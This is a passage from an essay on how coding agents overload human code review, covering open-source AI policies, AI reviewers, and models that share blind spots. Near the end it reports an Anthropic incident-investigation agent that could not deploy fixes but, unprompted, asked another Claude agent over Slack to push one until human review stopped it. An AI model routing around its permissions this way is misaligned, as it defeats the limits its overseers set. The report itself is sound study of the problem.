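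It is also uncertain whether agents cause people to review less carefully. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived, and compared them with 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. Awan attributes this to wider changes in software development, not to agents.

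The comparison is a reason for caution about blaming agents for every short review, or for the rise in approvals that Yu and colleagues interpreted as habituation. AI use more generally could still be a cause, because developers in the comparison group could have used AI privately and submitted the results under their own names, which would also have given their reviewers more code to read.

### Firms where review became slower and stricter

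The largest study, Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), finds that reviews became slower and more demanding after firms adopted agents, so too much code does not always lead to careless approval. Chen and Stratton used records from Jellyfish, a company whose software lets managers track their engineering teams' work. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and trials took longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton used these differences to estimate the effects of adoption.

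In the August 2026 version of the paper, which covers 718 firms, adopting coding agents raised lines of code by 30 percent and the number of changes by 23 percent. The number of tasks and larger projects that teams marked as complete did not increase significantly, and Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise of more than 12 percent. The tasks did not appear to have become bigger either, based on a model's predictions of their length. Meanwhile, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that review had become a bottleneck.

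A November version extends the data to August 2026 and covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises its estimates for firms that adopted agents:

| Measure | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Number of changes | +35.7% |
| Completed tasks | +13.7%, of borderline significance |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
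| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |

The new estimate of the increase in completed tasks is above the earlier version's limit of 12 percent, so the size of the gain is still uncertain. In both versions, the number of completed tasks grew much less than the amount of code.

Woodruff, who writes about software, had argued a few days earlier that most teams with too much code to review approve it without real scrutiny, and that their software breaks more often. Woodruff withdrew both claims after reading the November version, in which reviewers asked for more and bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

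These firms appear to have coped by adding review hours. Review labour rose by 43.4 percent and lines of code by 44 percent, so people spent about as much labour on each line as before, if the two estimates are comparable. Reviews still took 56 percent longer from start to finish. The average change grew by only about 6 percent, which explains little of the delay. Most of it probably came from waiting and from additional rounds of revision. Woodruff reports that changes waited 59.9 percent longer for a reviewer and that the active part of the review lasted 58.5 percent longer.

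Adding reviewers is harder than it seems from the labour total. Reviewers who already knew the code did 82.8 percent of the reviews. A firm can move a developer from writing code to reviewing it in a day, but knowledge of a system such as payments can take several years to build.

The amount of growth may explain why this account differs from the one from He and colleagues' company. The typical firm had 36 percent more changes to review, while the company had three times as many. A team using 42 percent of its review capacity reaches 60 percent if it writes 44 percent more code, and can still read all of it. If the team triples its output, it exceeds its capacity. At the company, the changes that human reviewers commented on also took longer, and the AI-written ones received slightly more comments. Firms may respond to moderate growth by working harder on review and start to bypass it only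 when growth continues. No study has yet followed enough firms through a tripling of output to confirm this.

Chen and Stratton's results are averages, so some firms may have become stricter while others became careless. Woodruff suspects that firms that pay to analyse their engineering work are more disciplined than most. Bug reports are also an imperfect measure, because counting them gives minor and serious faults equal weight, and the paper has no data on outages. Some of the additional comments may come from AI reviewers, which 79.1 percent of the firms had adopted, although people still did most of the reviewing and commenting.

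Woodruff sees the gap between code written and work finished as a sign that reviewers are catching bad changes and sending them back. That may explain part of the gap, but agents may also write more lines for the same task, and developers may try out ideas they never meant to finish. To show that reviewers' rejections cause the gap, one would have to look at what they rejected.

Other evidence also suggests that finished software grows more slowly than code, though it doesn't isolate the effect of review. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) examined more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and estimated that three generations of AI tools together raised the number of commits by 180 percent, but the number of projects by only 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. People also have to decide what to build, test it and persuade somebody to use it, and any of these steps can hold up a release.

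*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 45 percent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and half said the number of changes per developer had risen by at least 25 percent since they adopted AI tools. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, but even so, more than half of the respondents did not name review as the biggest bottleneck.

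The financial reward for speeding up review could be large. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton simulated the next five years and found that software output would rise by 57.8 percent by 2031 and then level off if review continued at its current pace. If review sped up as quickly as coding, output would rise by 341.4 percent. A five-year simulation of such a fast-changing technology is very uncertain, but a gap that wide gives managers a strong reason to ask why reviews take so long. Woodruff fears that firms will respond by approving more changes automatically or by setting targets for the time to merge. Approval times would then fall even if reviewers had not learned to understand changes faster, and a chart of those times would not show the difference.

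## Reducing and refusing changes before review

A team that cannot read every change it receives can try to reduce the number sent to it. Open-source projects rely on this most, because anyone can send them a change and their maintainers, who decide what to merge, usually cannot hire reviewers. Coding agents have made changes much easier to write and send, but a maintainer may still need hours to judge one.

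The maintainers of OCaml, a programming language, faced this imbalance when a user sent them a change of about 13,000 lines, mostly written by Claude. The change added debugging information in the DWARF format, which lets a debugger match a running program to its source code. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 43 hours to read it. The contributor explained in *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, a thread on OCaml's forum, that they were not a compiler developer by trade and wanted to debug OCaml programs on a Mac. They also quoted a remark from the discussion of the change that the difficulty was finding an approach whose maintenance burden the maintainers would accept.

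The OCaml maintainers refused the change because, according to 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*, they were concerned about copyright, lacked people to review it, and thought it did not fit the project's practices. *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (2026) adds that the code wasn't necessarily bad, but the maintainers found AI-written code "more taxing" to review. The contributor reported that an AI analysis of the code's attribution had found substantial differences, but the maintainers would have had to check that analysis too.

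Many projects now have written rules for AI-assisted changes. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) found that these rules are meant to protect maintainers' scarce attention, keep someone accountable, and leave newcomers a way to learn.

### Smaller and stacked changes

The mildest rule limits the size of each change. An author with a long change can submit it as a stack, a series of small changes that each build on the one before. If an author splits 2,000 lines into ten parts of 200, a reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour can finish each part in 40 minutes. All ten still take 6 hours and 40 minutes, the same as the original.

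Splitting a change also lets a reviewer finish a part in one sitting and send back a bad part without rejecting the rest. Someone else's urgent fix doesn't have to wait for a review of nearly seven hours to finish.

But splitting can hide how the parts interact. Suppose that on the ticket site, the second part makes the payment code ignore a repeated request and finish without an error. The eighth part emails a ticket whenever the payment code finishes without an error. Both look sensible, but together they send two tickets for one payment. A reviewer who sees only one of them is unlikely to notice.

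Revisions can also give reviewers more to read. If the author rewrites the second of ten parts, the eight after it may also have to change. In *Rejecting AI-generated code*, another OCaml forum thread, a software maintainer described a contributor who reworked a change on top of newer code while it was being reviewed, so the maintainer had to start the review again from the beginning.

Some work is hard to split. The OCaml contributor also sent a 22,000-line change to a package for the Julia programming language. When someone in the discussion *AI-generated enhancements and examples for StaticCompiler.jl* suggested extracting manageable pieces, the contributor replied that debugging information cannot be added piecemeal. That claim is probably too strong, since a project can merge code before anything uses it, but reviewers would then have to approve the early pieces without seeing whether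 the whole works.

A limit on the size of each change reduces reviewers' workload only if it leads authors to submit fewer lines in total. For example, an author who has to split a change into ten parts and justify each one may find that two are unnecessary.

### Making the author read first

A project can instead move some of the reading to the change's author. *AI writes code faster* recommends that authors briefly state each change's purpose, provide proof that it works, give its level of risk, identify the parts that AI wrote, and point out one or two places where they want a person's judgement. Authors can also run an AI tool over the change and fix what it finds before asking anyone to review it.

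This saves reviewers time only if the author does the reading. In the Julia discussion, the contributor said that an AI stays honest if its user remembers to ask whether it has taken shortcuts or left tests unfinished, but admitted to not having asked at the end. A Julia maintainer then closed the change as "slop", complaining about unreviewed code and fake tests. The maintainer invited the contributor to submit separate, single-purpose changes after reviewing and understanding them.

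*Who Pays the Review Cost?* also examined what reviewers demand before they start reading. Its researchers recruited respondents through nearly 3,900 public email addresses of developers and on LinkedIn. Respondents could choose several conditions that an AI-written change must meet:

| Condition for starting a review | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| It passes automated tests or checks | 66.5% |
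| It has a clear description or purpose | 56.9% |
| There is evidence that a known person will maintain it | 41.8% |
| Somebody explicitly states that they own it | 32.2% |
| The same conditions as for any other change | 19.2% |

The most common reason respondents chose for postponing or skipping a review was a vague or generic AI-written description, at 64.9 percent. About half would put off a very large change that the author had not divided clearly, or one that altered behaviour without tests. Only 8.4 percent said they try to review everything fairly regardless of such problems.

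The paper uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to reviewers when an author omits the reasons, the testing or the name of a responsible person. Respondents generally thought it fair to be stricter with authors who left them this work, but not merely because AI wrote the code. The study did not measure how much reviewing time the conditions save. An agent can also meet the first two conditions even if its user has not read the code.

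### Disclosure of AI use

Many projects ask contributors to disclose AI use. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies on AI use, 245 of them from the 2,000 most popular GitHub projects that met their criteria. They found policies in only about one in eight of those 2,000 projects. Of all 281 policies, 48.8 percent require disclosure and 46.6 percent don't mention it.

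The rules differ between projects, so a contributor who follows one project's rule may break another's. RustPython, for example, asks contributors to name the agent after the words "Assisted-by" and forbids the "Co-authored-by" line that some agents add by default.

Disclosing AI use helps a reviewer know which questions to ask, but it doesn't shorten the code. Disclosure also relies on honesty. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, added a question about AI use to the form for reporting security problems. After three or four reports, people stopped admitting they had used AI.

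Some evidence suggests that policies change behaviour. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a 2026 study by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich, which found that projects' adoption of explicit AI policies was associated with more disclosure, richer discussion during review and differences in code quality. The policies may not have caused these differences, since a project that writes a policy may also be tightening its reviews in other ways. Richer discussion may improve the code, but it also takes reviewers' time.

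### Caps and limits on who may submit

The Kilo Code project, which develops an open-source coding agent, asks contributors to have no more than three changes open at once. A contributor who reaches this cap must wait for the maintainers to deal with one change before sending another, so the speed of review limits how fast each person can submit. But three changes of 2,000 lines each still take 20 hours to read, and the cap doesn't reduce the load when a hundred people send one change each. Hora and colleagues found limits on the number of changes in only three policies.

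Requiring permission before anyone submits code can save more reading. Docusaurus, a tool for building websites, requires permission for significant changes because it sometimes receives 1,000 lines of obviously AI-written code for features nobody requested. A maintainer can turn down a proposal after reading one paragraph. The OCaml contributor had sensed before submitting that the maintainers were against the idea, so a rule like this might have let them decide without 13,000 lines of code.

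Vitest's maintainers label changes to the testing tool that appear to be fully automated. These changes close after three days unless a real person responds.

Other projects restrict particular groups. Mypy, which checks Python code for errors, closes new contributors' changes if they are mostly AI-written with little human input. PocketBase, a database project, is temporarily accepting changes only from existing collaborators, and asks others to open a discussion with a link to their own copy of the code. Ghostty, a terminal program, blocks people who submit bad AI-written work and keeps a public list of them that other projects can use. Stenberg found at curl that blocking has limits, because a banned person can open another account the next day.

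### Outright refusal

Hora and colleagues found that 14.9 percent of policies forbid AI-written code, while 83.3 percent permit or encourage it, usually with conditions. But a project that permits AI may still refuse many changes. The researchers counted 188 measures against poor AI-written work, and 91 of them involved closing changes with little or no review. Maintainers save the most time when they can refuse a change at a glance, but this means judging it by appearance, so they may reject careful work that merely looks AI-written.

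*The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog, announced that the project would stop paying for reports of security faults on January 31, 2026, removing a reason to submit bad work. The programme had run since April 2019. The reports created the same imbalance as code changes, because an AI could write a convincing report in minutes, while a maintainer had to investigate whether the fault existed.

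Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* that the share of valid reports fell from roughly one in six to one in twenty or thirty. The maintainers therefore had to read three to five times as many reports to find each real fault. In its own notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, curl blames the rewards for encouraging people to "find and make up" problems.

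Curl still accepts valid reports but does not pay for them. A ban on AI would have excluded useful reports. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

Debian's developers voted in August 2026 against banning AI-assisted contributions. The ban was one of eight proposals, which Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) sets out in full. It would have become part of the Social Contract, Debian's founding statement of principles. It needed three times as many votes for as against, but received 144 for and 257 against. The ban would have exempted software that Debian packages from other projects. Its proposer acknowledged that enforcement could be a challenge and relied on members' good faith.

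The winning proposal neither endorses nor prohibits AI. Under it, contributors are expected to understand, review and test AI output before submitting it, and to seek agreement before making automated changes that affect many packages. It encourages but does not require disclosure. According to Debian's *vote 002 results* (2026), 425 people voted. They preferred this proposal to the ban by 287 to 115. They also preferred it, by 203 to 148, to a similar proposal under which contributors should disclose substantial AI use.

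Debian makes authors responsible for reading a change before reviewers do, but gives reviewers no new way to check that they have. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out that reviewers can still judge only from the code.

### The cost to newcomers

Refusing changes from newcomers gives reviewers less to read now, but open-source projects recruit future maintainers from among those newcomers. Afroz and colleagues studied more than 1.2 million changes in 294 popular projects from 2023 to 2025. They used the first two years to predict what would have happened in 2025 if earlier trends had continued, then compared the prediction with what happened.

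The projects received about 520 more changes a week than predicted. People who contributed only once to a project sent about 25 of these, and returning contributors sent almost all the rest. Calculating from the study's percentages, I estimate that one-time contributors sent only 5 to 6 percent of all changes in 2025. Refusing all their changes would therefore save reviewers little time, unless those changes take far longer to judge than other people's. Excluding every newcomer would save more, since newcomers who came back count as returning contributors, but the project would also lose those who would have stayed.

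Projects also merged a smaller share of changes from one-time contributors, roughly 41 percent instead of the predicted 50 percent, a drop of 18 percent. The study has no data on who used AI, and the drop could reflect worse submissions, stricter maintainers, or both. Its estimates are also hard to reconcile, because the merge rate fell by about 3.5 percent among returning contributors but only 1.1 percent overall, less than in either group. The drop for one-time contributors is large enough to take seriously, but its exact size is doubtful.

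Afroz and colleagues then asked 229 open-source practitioners which measures they would be likely to adopt:

| Measure | Likely to adopt |
|---|---|
| Stricter automated tests and checks | 73% |
| Closing changes with obvious warning signs, without review | 71% |
| Asking contributors to show that they understand the change | 67% |
| Requiring disclosure of AI use | 63% |
| Asking for plans or permission before review | 62% |
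| Requiring verified identity or a member's endorsement | 39% |
| Sharing the sorting of changes among more people | 34% |

The two most popular measures need little effort from maintainers. Afroz and colleagues warn of a "rigidity trap", in which a project protects its reviewers today but runs short of maintainers years later. This is plausible, but the data end in 2025, too early to show such a shortage.

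Respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* were less inclined to shut newcomers out. When asked about newcomers who seemed to have sent AI-written code without intending to stay, only 12.6 percent said they would close changes that looked like unmodified AI output. More than half would first ask the person to demonstrate understanding, and 38.1 percent would ask them to discuss the problem before submitting code. Respondents may have given the answer that sounded kinder, or they may receive fewer unwanted changes than the projects that wrote strict policies.

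When deciding whether to take a newcomer seriously, 82.4 percent of respondents gave great weight to a professional response to early feedback, compared with 23.4 percent for an active GitHub profile. Asking a few questions about the change may therefore be a fairer filter than banning newcomers. It takes a maintainer a few minutes, and someone who has done the work can answer easily. However, Afroz and colleagues expect agents to learn to pass such tests, and it is unknown how quickly.

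## AI tools as reviewers

Even strict rules leave a project with changes to review, and many teams now use AI reviewers alongside human ones. An AI reviewer does not get tired and can start within minutes. How much work it can save human reviewers depends on what people do with its comments and whether it misses the same faults as the agent that wrote the code.

### How an AI reviewer works

The simplest AI reviewers receive only the changed lines and an instruction to look for problems, but most current tools use far more information. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how CodeRabbit, the most widely installed review tool on GitHub, copies the whole project and maps which parts of the code depend on each other. It also runs more than 25 conventional checking programs and draws on past bug reports and developers' earlier feedback.

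Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that the company sells and also runs on nearly all of its own changes. According to the tool's documentation, Anthropic's *Code Review*, when someone opens a change, several agents examine it and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different kind of problem. A further step checks each suspected problem against what the code actually does and discards false alarms. The tool then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining problems by severity and comments on the relevant lines, but it does not approve or block the change.

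A project can also give the tool a file of rules. The ticket site's rules might be that every payment change must include a test for failed payments and that the tool should ignore generated files.

A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. Developers at the customer-support company that He and colleagues studied averaged 44.3 changes a month, so reviewing every change this way would cost roughly $660 to $1,100 per developer per month. The actual cost might be lower, because half of that company's changes had 61 lines or fewer.

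Designers have to decide how sure the tool must be before it comments. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that OpenAI accepted a reviewer that misses somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that keeps bothering them. Their reasoning can be written as a formula, where p is the chance that a comment is correct:

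Expected benefit = p × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a correct comment saves 30 minutes of later repairs, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment is then worth posting if it has more than a 37.5 percent chance of being correct. If a correct comment would save more than about five hours of repairs, a 5 percent chance is enough. A tool that posts no comments on a change may therefore have detected possible faults but rated them below its threshold for posting.

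AI reviewers perform much better when they can see the rest of the code. Trębacz and colleagues found that a GPT-5 reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole project and run code.

Whether an AI reviewer catches a bug can also depend on the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a faulty change that the company released on March 26, 2026. The change was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it kept clearing the reasoning at every later step, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of tests all missed the bug. When engineers later gave two models the change and the other code needed to understand it, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

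The test covered one bug that the engineers already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how many bugs either model would catch in general. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 three weeks after the bug, so a result for one model can be out of date within a month.

### Comments for the author

A team can have the author fix what the AI finds before anyone else looks at the change, show the AI's comments to a human reviewer, or let the AI's verdict replace a person's. The author mainly needs to know whether the comments are worth acting on.

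| Reviewer and period | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit in 239 open-source projects, September 2023 to September 2025 (Lin and colleagues) | Comments accepted, among those that got a reply | 36.4% |
| 16 AI reviewers in 300 open-source projects, to November 2025 (Zhong and colleagues) | Suggestions adopted | 16.6%, against 56.5% for people's suggestions |
| OpenAI's reviewer on the company's own code, late 2025 (Trębacz and colleagues) | Comments that led to a code change | 52.7% |
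| Anthropic's reviewer on the company's own code, early 2026 (Anthropic) | Findings that engineers marked as incorrect | Under 1% |

These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the tools. Only about 9 percent of CodeRabbit's comments got a reply. Developers who agree with a comment may just fix the code, while those who disagree are more likely to explain why, so acceptance may have been higher than 36 percent. Missing feedback also makes Anthropic's tool look better than it is, because an engineer who ignores a bad comment without marking it leaves no record that it was wrong.

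Lin and colleagues also looked at why developers rejected comments. About 24 percent of the comments with replies were false alarms. In one, CodeRabbit warned that a program might keep loading pages of results forever, but the server decided whether there was another page. Another 24 percent were technically sound but unwanted, such as advice to add error handling to a prototype whose developer had left it out on purpose. The acceptance rate rose by about half a percentage point a month, so the tool has probably improved since the data ended.

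About 76 percent of CodeRabbit's comments concerned how the program functions, whereas human reviewers mostly find maintainability defects. An AI reviewer may therefore help most with functional faults, the kind people report least. However, CodeRabbit was less reliable on these faults. Developers rejected more than a third of its comments about them as invalid, compared with a quarter of its comments about maintainability.

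AI review tools rarely produce questions about the purpose of a change. In Zhong and colleagues' data, more than 95 percent of their comments either suggested an improvement or pointed out a defect. The AI suggestions that developers adopted also increased the code's size and complexity more than people's suggestions did, which leaves more for the next person to read.

An AI reviewer can add a lot where people have little time, as Anthropic's own figures show. The share of the company's changes that got substantive review comments rose from 16 percent before it introduced the tool to 54 percent by March 2026. The tool found problems in 84 percent of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31 percent of changes of under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5.

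The AI reviewer reported fewer than 7.5 issues per thousand lines in large changes and more than ten in small ones. Defect density also fell with size at Cisco, which SmartBear took as a sign that human reviewers had reached their limit. Fatigue can't explain the drop for an AI reviewer. Large changes may contain more routine code, although language models can also do worse on long inputs.

In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, a deputy head of security at Anthropic, writes that the company's automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. This estimate is more useful than a count of review comments, which doesn't show how much harm the comments prevented. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell AI reviewers and have reason to present them favorably, but even by this estimate, the reviews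 would have missed about two thirds of those bugs.

### Comments for the human reviewer

An AI review might save a human reviewer time, or it might lead them to look only where the AI has already looked. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* with 29 developers, who did 72 reviews of short programs. The researchers had planted 48 issues in the programs, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors.

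In a third of the reviews, the developers worked alone. In another third, they started from a review that ChatGPT wrote using GPT-4. In the rest, they started from a review that pointed out every planted issue. The researchers had written this review themselves but told the developers it was automatic.

| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in a typical final review | 50% | 50% | 100% |
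| Average number of issues of any kind | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Different lines that the group commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

ChatGPT's review led developers to report more issues, but the extra ones were mostly minor. The differences in time could be due to chance, but there was no sign that developers saved time. Even the complete review did not make them faster, because they still had to read each comment and check it against the code.

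ChatGPT's reviews identified 42 percent of the planted issues on average. Developers who were given these reviews found 50 percent, about the same as the unaided group. They would have found about 71 percent (1 − 0.58 × 0.50) if they had kept every issue ChatGPT identified and searched for the rest as well as the unaided group did. They kept most of ChatGPT's comments but added few of their own, and different developers tended to comment on the same lines.

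The experiment was small, and its estimate is so uncertain that ChatGPT's review could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted issue. The developers were also reading unfamiliar programs, and GPT-4 is far weaker than the models of late 2026. A current tool would probably find more of the issues, but that wouldn't necessarily make developers search more widely. It might give them less reason to, since those given the complete review also tended to stay with the lines it pointed out.

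Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code before seeing the AI's comments. This should catch more faults, but it takes at least as much human time as review without AI, so it doesn't help a team that cannot read all its changes. Newman and colleagues found no link between using AI review and an easier workload.

Many teams use human reviewers mainly to check the AI's comments. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner reported on, 74 percent of respondents said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. This protects the code's author from false alarms, but it cannot catch faults that the AI did not flag. Someone has to read the code that received no comments to find those.

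### Approval without a human reviewer

Some evidence suggests that changes do worse when only an AI reviews them. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (April 2026), Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues compared agents' changes on GitHub that had received comments but no formal approval or rejection.

| Who commented | Changes | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
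| Only AI reviewers | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

The 23-point gap does not measure how well AI reviewers work. People tend to comment on changes that interest them, while everybody may have ignored a change that has only automatic comments. More of the changes with only automatic comments were also still open. Excluding open changes, the merge rates are 56 percent for this group and 76 percent for the other. Merge rate is also a poor measure of any reviewer, since a good reviewer should prevent some merges.

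Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that useless comments were causing people to abandon changes. They looked at the 98 changes that only AI had reviewed and that closed without merging, and searched the comments for keywords related to serious matters such as crashes, security and design. In 60 percent of the changes, at most 30 percent of the comments matched.

The study concluded that noisy automatic comments contribute substantially to abandonment, but it did not examine the comments on the 127 merged changes, which may have been just as noisy. GitHub's security scanner had also reviewed 36 of the 98 changes, so the result is not only about general-purpose AI reviewers. The study gives good reason to believe that many automatic comments in 2025 were of little use, but not that they caused changes to be abandoned.

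The AI reviewer often belongs to the same product as the agent that wrote the code. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (August 2026), Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified 2.83 million agent-written changes in public projects. An AI had reviewed 248,641 of them, or 8.8 percent, and in about 84 percent of these, the product that wrote the change also reviewed it. The number of agent-written changes with an AI review grew from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third.

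AI reviews a much larger share of agents' changes in popular projects, about 35 percent in Duma and colleagues' data. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could not tell whether a person had also read the changes, so their figures do not show how many went ahead after review by AI alone.

Researchers found no obvious sign that AI tools review their own code more leniently. GitHub's Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on changes it had written and 1.49 on changes by other agents. But the changes may have differed in size and difficulty, and the number of comments does not show whether the reviewer found the faults that mattered.

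In the LeadDev survey, 47 percent of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells a separate review tool and benefits if readers find this alarming. Most of these organisations still use human reviewers too, since 82 percent of respondents said that developers manually review most or all AI-written code. The 45 percent who called review capacity their main bottleneck have a reason to reduce that manual review.

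When Anthropic announced its reviewer in March 2026, it said people still decided whether to approve changes. According to Clinton's article, software approves changes to some of the company's code and people check a sample of those approvals, while other code still needs strict human approval. Meta also lets software approve some low-risk changes.

### When writer and reviewer miss the same faults

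A coding agent usually checks its own work before submitting a change. Suppose this check misses 30 percent of defects and an AI reviewer would miss 40 percent. If the two miss defects independently, 12 percent get past both (0.30 × 0.40).

AI reviewers may not be independent of the agents that wrote the code. If an agent wrongly assumes that a ticket site's customers never retry a failed payment, a reviewer built on the same model and reading the same description may well assume the same and find nothing wrong.

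If a and b are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses, the share of defects that both miss is

ab + r√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.224, or about 23 percent. For 1,000 defects, the results are as follows:

| Correlation | Missed by the agent's own check | Then caught by the reviewer | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 180 | 120 |
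| 0.25 | 300 | 124 | 176 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 68 | 232 |
| 0.8 | 300 | almost none | 300 |

The reviewer can detect 60 percent of all defects in every row, but in the last row the agent has already removed nearly all the defects the reviewer can detect. A team that tested this reviewer on a random set of known bugs would get the same good score in every case and would not learn how much the reviewer adds. To learn that, the team would have to test it on bugs the agent had missed.

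There is good evidence that different models make similar mistakes, although nobody has established how closely the errors of current coding agents and AI reviewers are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models got the same question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have produced 33 percent agreement.

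Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern holds for code, a second company's model will provide less of an independent check as both models improve. The 60 percent figure cannot go into the formula as a correlation, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong and does not include how often both were wrong.

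*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) studied errors in code. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote on each result. The method works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson found in an experiment that programs written by different people often failed on the same inputs.

The 2026 study tested the same idea with 23 models and found that failures clustered in a few kinds of bug, which recurred across agents and programming languages. Combining three versions still made the results more reliable on average. A second opinion from an AI can therefore be useful, but a calculation that assumes independent errors will overstate its value. The same caution applies to two human reviewers.

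### A different model or a fresh start

Teams often try to avoid shared blind spots by having one company's model review another's work. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (July 2026) tested this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each wrote solutions to programming tasks, then reviewed and revised its own solutions and the other's.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing solutions fixed | Working solutions broken | Net gain |
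|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 | 5 | +21 |
| Codex | Codex | 21 | 6 | +15 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 | 13 | −10 |

Switching to a different reviewer helped Codex's work a little and made Claude's worse. Claude wrote better solutions on these tasks, so Codex had fewer faults to find in them and more working code to damage. Claude's review of Codex's work gained six more solutions than Codex's review of its own, which could be due to different blind spots or to Claude's greater ability. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (October 2026), which compares reviewers from several companies, reports that its design cannot separate these explanations either.

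When a team chooses an AI reviewer, a model's ability to find faults in this kind of code matters at least as much as who made the model. Both models now have successors, so their ranking may no longer hold. The broken solutions are also a reason to let an AI reviewer comment on code but not edit it, unless tests can catch what it breaks.

A cheaper option is to have the same model review the code in a new session. The new session leaves out the conversation in which the model justified its choices, but the model still has the same training and probably many of the same habits. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's coding agent and reviewer use the same underlying model for different tasks. Authors changed the code after 46 percent of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by the agent, compared with 53 percent on human-written changes.

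When the researchers gave the reviewer less computation, its ability to find known bugs also fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. Shared blind spots could explain both results, but so could subtler bugs in the AI-written code. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code, but they warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

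Clinton is more confident about separation. Anthropic assigns each change to several review agents with separate contexts and narrow tasks, and Clinton writes that these agents do not share biases and blind spots. Narrow tasks probably make the agents notice different things, but if they all run on similar Claude models, Kim and colleagues' results suggest that they will still share some errors. Anthropic also tests its new AI reviewers by trying to slip malicious changes past them, which is a better way to find out whether they share errors, particularly if the changes resemble mistakes that Claude makes.

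Agents can also cooperate when they are supposed to check each other. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that investigated incidents and could write up its findings but not deploy a fix. After an upgrade to its model, it contacted another Claude agent over Slack, without being told to, and asked it to push the fix. The second agent could write code, and the change went forward until human review stopped it.

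## Sending only the riskier changes to people

A team that does not trust AI reviewers with every change can let software approve the changes least likely to do harm and have people review the rest. To do that, it has to estimate each change's risk before anyone reads it. Meta, where agents have added far more changes than reviewers can handle, has published the most detailed account of such a system.

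### Estimating risk before anyone reads the code

A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause an incident. At Meta, incidents include faults that break a product's main functions with no workaround, or that cause serious privacy, security or billing problems.

The company first used risk scores to relax its code freezes, the periods around holidays and big events when developers could merge very little. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes how experts used to list the parts of the code that developers should not change. In past records, those lists would have held back 27.3 percent of changes and caught 38 percent of incidents. A statistical model that held back the same number of changes would have caught 60.8 percent. Its strongest predictors were earlier incidents,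 the number of reviewers and the number of files.

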